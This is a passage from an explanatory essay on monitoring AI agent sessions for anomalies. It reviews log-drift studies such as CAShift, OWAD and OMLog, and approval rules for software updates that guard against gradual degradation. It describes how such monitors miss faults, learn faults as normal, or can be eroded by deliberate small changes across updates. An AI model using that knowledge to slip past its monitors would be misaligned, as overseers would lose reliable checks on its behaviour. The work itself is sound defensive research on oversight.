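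Robust estimates, such as the median and the median absolute deviation, help when the fault is fairly common. Suppose 10% of sessions have a fault that takes 25 calls on average, the rest take 11, and both groups have a standard deviation of 2. The overall average is 12.4 and the standard deviation is 4.7, so a limit three standard deviations above the average is about 26 calls and misses three quarters of the faulty sessions. The robust estimates put the limit at about 18, and nearly every faulty session exceeds it. But if the 10% were instead complicated refunds that properly take 25 calls, the detector would flag nearly all of them too.

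Trimming means dropping the highest scores before setting the limit. Dropping the top 2% would work perfectly in the first example, but only because we know 2% of sessions are faulty. If the baseline was clean, trimming removes 200 ordinary sessions, and the new limit flags about 2.1% of harmless sessions instead of 0.1%. At 500 sessions a day, that is about ten false alarms a day instead of one every two days.

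People can also read a random sample of sessions before the operator accepts the baseline. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 2% of sessions, they must read 149, which takes about 25 hours at ten minutes each. For a fault in 0.1% of sessions, they must read 2,995, which takes about 500 hours. They also have to recognise the fault. But of these remedies, only reading can find a fault present in every session, because robust estimates and trimming assume that most sessions are sound.

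Test runs before release can supply thousands of sessions for the baseline on the first day. At ten cents a run, 10,000 runs cost $1,000. They involve no outside attackers, which live sessions may, but a fault in the new version will appear in them too. Test requests are tidier than real ones, so a detector trained only on them will flag customers who ask two questions at once or paste in an entire email thread. The operator will still have to add live sessions to the baseline.

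### When a harmless change is larger than an attack

*CAShift* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a cloud computing study, is the most systematic test of how anomaly detectors for security logs perform when normal behaviour changes. The researchers recorded system calls, the requests that programs make to an operating system, from web applications running in containers. They collected 27,000 traces of normal activity by simulated users and replayed 20 kinds of attack. They then trained eight detectors on WordPress 6.2 with a common container runtime (the software that starts and isolates containers), and tested them after changing the application, the WordPress version or the runtime, one at a time. The version tests went from a newer release to older ones, so they only approximate an update.

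The best detector was a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs a log, with a large reconstruction error treated as a sign of an attack. Its F-measure was 0.99 on the original set-up, 0.93 on both other applications, and 0.94 and 0.84 on the older versions. On the two other runtimes, it fell to 0.67 and 0.69 because only about half of the detector's alarms were correct, although it still caught nearly every attack. A program that flagged everything would also score 0.67 on a test with equal numbers of attacks and normal traces.

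The runtimes caused so much trouble because they changed the logs more than the attacks did. One of them, gVisor, intercepts system calls for security. The frequency of a single system call differed by up to 4.67% between attack logs and normal logs, but by more than 30% between runtimes. A detector that measures distance from the old baseline will rank a change of runtime above most attacks.

Some of the drop in performance came from outdated thresholds. A simpler autoencoder had an F-measure of only 0.61 under gVisor, but its AUROC was 0.88, so its scores still ranked most attacks above most normal traces. Moving the threshold might have recovered much of the lost performance without retraining.

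Yu and colleagues also retrained the detectors on part of the new logs, after removing attacks from them. These are the F-measures of the variational autoencoder when they picked the new logs at random:

| Changed to | No retraining | 10% of new logs | 50% of new logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinja2 (application) | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Joomla (application) | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| WordPress 4.8 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
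| WordPress 5.6 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| gVisor (runtime) | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| cri-o (runtime) | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

A little retraining made the detector work in cases where it had failed, but made it worse in cases where it had been working. An operator would therefore need to test the retrained detector against the old one before switching, which requires some labelled attacks or faults. The scores are somewhat inflated because Yu and colleagues tried various settings and reported the best result for each case.

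Labelling was most of the work. Training took one minute on one graphics processor, but labelling 10% of the new logs meant labelling somewhat more than 100 traces, each with about 50,000 entries.

### Earlier methods of learning a new normal

Researchers had been trying to reduce that labelling for several years. DeepLog's feedback method needed a person to correct each false alarm after it happened. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, instead asked people to check a small selection of new data before each update of the detector. Their system, OWAD, works in four steps:

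1. Replace each score with its rank among normal scores, so that 0.8 means that 80% of normal data look less normal.
2. Compare the old and new ranks with a shuffling test to decide whether normal behaviour has changed.
3. Find the smallest set of new samples that, together with old ones, reproduces the new distribution. People label only the new samples in this set and remove any anomalies.
4. Retrain the detector on the selected data, with a penalty for changing the parts of the network that matter most for old behaviour that is still valid.

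The third step saves most of the work. If 70% of an agent's sessions look the same as before the update and 30% follow a new route, sessions from before the update can represent the 70%, and people need to read only examples of the new route.

On the Blue Gene/L supercomputer logs, OWAD used labels for at most 30% of the new data and cut DeepLog's false alarms in the first test period from 2,404 to 1,491 and its missed anomalies from 135 to 120. Two periods later, with no further retraining, DeepLog raised 2,519 false alarms with OWAD's update, compared with 6,585 without it.

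Han and colleagues also tried OWAD for 18 weeks at a Chinese electricity company. On one device, weekly false alarms had grown from 68 to 3,103, mainly because a system update changed the order in which services started. With OWAD's retraining in week 9, the count in week 18 was 98. On another device, a gradual change in users and file transfers had raised false alarms from 45 to 1,678, and OWAD cut them to 154. An operator needed about half an hour to label roughly 200 selected logs from one device.

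The trial of OWAD counted only false alarms, because nobody knew which real anomalies the company's logs contained. A detector that had learned an attack as normal would also have produced fewer alerts. Han and colleagues left wrong labels and deliberate attacks on OWAD to future work.

In *Data Drift Monitoring for Log Anomaly Detection Pipelines* (2023), IBM researchers Wani, Ackerman and colleagues focused on when to retrain a detector. They distinguished anomalies from drift mainly by duration. Their software counts each type of log line in every ten-second window. It then computes a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the recent proportions explain the data than the baseline proportions do. When the factor exceeds 20, the software alerts a person, who decides whether to retrain the detector.

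An evaluation on five services mixed logs from 2022 into logs from 2020. When the test used only the latest 100 windows, it raised a false alarm before the change in none of the 50 runs for one service but in 86% of them for another. Using the full history reduced the highest false-alarm rate to 30% but slowed detection. For one service, the average delay rose from 76 windows (about 13 minutes) to 187 (about 31 minutes). The change was easy to detect because the 2022 logs shared almost no line types with the 2020 logs.

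In another trial, Wani and colleagues caused a chain of failures in a demonstration application, and the test flagged the failures as drift. The test had correctly detected a lasting change in the logs, but retraining on them would have taught the detector to treat a broken application as normal. How long a change lasts can't show whether it is a fault, so a person needs to decide whether to retrain.

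*OMLog* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that retrains only when a new batch of logs contains unknown events or differs enough from the previous batch. To measure the difference, it compares similarity within batches with similarity between them, much as Gao and colleagues compared model answers. About 62% of the Blue Gene/L batches showed no such difference from the previous batch, so skipping them saves a lot of computing. When OMLog does retrain, a second model selects the sequences it classifies as normal with high confidence, using log-line headers such as the component's name and the severity level.

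OMLog's F-measure was 93.7% on the stable HDFS logs and 64.8% on the changing Blue Gene/L logs, where LogOnline, the best similar method, scored 56.5%. On Blue Gene/L, nearly half of OMLog's alarms were false, and it missed about a quarter of the anomalies. Tian and colleagues also tested repeatedly during training and kept the best results, which an operator cannot do in live use. A more basic weakness is that the selection step can accept a faulty sequence with ordinary headers as normal and add it to the training data. OMLog also compares each batch with the one before, so a slow drift could stay below its limit, as it can with any rolling baseline.

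*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) describes a more recent system that also uses a model's labels instead of people's. The paper reports F-measures up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's on network traffic, but the comparison is not quite equal because its detector learns from labelled attacks as well as normal traffic, while OWAD learns from normal data alone. The model would label a new kind of fault "normal" if it looked more like normal traffic than like the known attacks.

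### From server logs to agents

None of these experiments involved AI agents, but some of their lessons probably apply. Changing the runtime under WordPress is like replacing the model under an agent, because the users and their tasks stay the same while most of the small steps change. Sanna's backdoor detectors failed in a similar way when the model changed. Replacing the model will therefore probably disrupt a detector more than a new instruction does, and the best detector for the old version may not be the best for the new one.

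Labelling agent sessions would take longer than labelling the electricity company's logs, on which the operator spent about nine seconds each. If each session took ten minutes, 200 sessions would take 33 hours. The sessions are also harder to judge. Yu and colleagues knew which traces were attacks because they had launched the attacks themselves, but a reviewer who sees an agent skip an address check has to know whether the new instructions allow it.

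Server software writes most of its log lines from fixed templates, so a new kind of line is good evidence that something has changed. A new tool name in an agent's log is similar evidence. But the text of an agent's messages is different almost every time, so a rule that retrained the detector on anything unfamiliar would run constantly.

### Approving a new baseline

Someone has to decide when the new baseline is fit for use. The developers want their update to succeed and the reviewers want fewer alerts, so both have a reason to accept too much as normal. It makes sense for the person responsible for the agent's work, such as the head of customer service, to decide instead, advised by someone who read the random sample and did not work on the update. The approver also needs an approved reference to compare each update with, because small losses add up over many updates, just as small increases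 in tool calls do. If an agent decides 95% of refunds correctly and each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower that to 85%.

Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A new drug may win approval by being "not much worse" than an existing one, and the next by being not much worse than that, so small losses can add up. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same risk in medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting companies update such software under rules agreed in advance. The risk is greater for software because companies can update it quickly and cheaply.

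They simulated a diagnostic program whose maker keeps proposing new versions. An update could pass if it was at most five percentage points worse on each measure and better on at least one. The measures were sensitivity (the share of sick patients the program identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, in alternation, so both slowly declined. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the average sensitivity of the final approved version:

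| Compare each update with | Slowly worsening proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (never update) | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| The last approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| The first version | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Comparing each update with the last version let about nine bad updates through in the first simulation. Comparing with the first version failed in the second simulation because the first version was poor, so later versions could lose much of what the program had gained and still pass. Only comparing with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

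That rule tests a proposal against the oldest approved version, then the next, and stops at the first failure. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals, because a company that keeps submitting versions will eventually get a bad one through by luck. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 in any stretch of about 15 rounds. Each round of tests uses part of this allowance until the round drops out of the stretch. A variant increases the allowance whenever a version proves clearly better than the previous benchmark.

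The strict rule slows improvement. When every proposal was four points better than the version in use, average sensitivity over the whole simulation was 0.75 under the strict rule, 0.77 when the test used only the last version and 0.79 when every update passed automatically. Feng and colleagues also concede that no automatic rule can control errors indefinitely without becoming very slow. They suggest having experts do a full review every couple of years and using the rule for updates in between.

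An operator of an agent can record the best approved result on each measure and require every new version to come within one point of it. Ten updates can then lower a result by about one point in total instead of ten, apart from errors in the tests. Keeping those errors small takes many test cases. If about 95% of decisions are correct, each version needs about 8,600 cases before a difference of one point equals three standard errors. Testing both versions on the same cases reduces this number, and a wider margin reduces it much further but allows a larger loss. Slow change can also be deliberate, since anyone who can influence several updates can keep each one within the margin.

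The rule assumes that the ranking of the versions stays the same over time, which is often untrue for agents. In a simulation where inferior versions sometimes looked better for a while, the strict rule approved some of them, and average sensitivity was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the guarantees of the earlier rules also hold only if the data come from one unchanging distribution, and looks for rules that work when it shifts. An agent's customers change with the seasons and with the company's products. A result of 95% from last spring may have come from easier questions, so if the old version still runs, the operator should test it again on this month's cases before using it to judge the new one.
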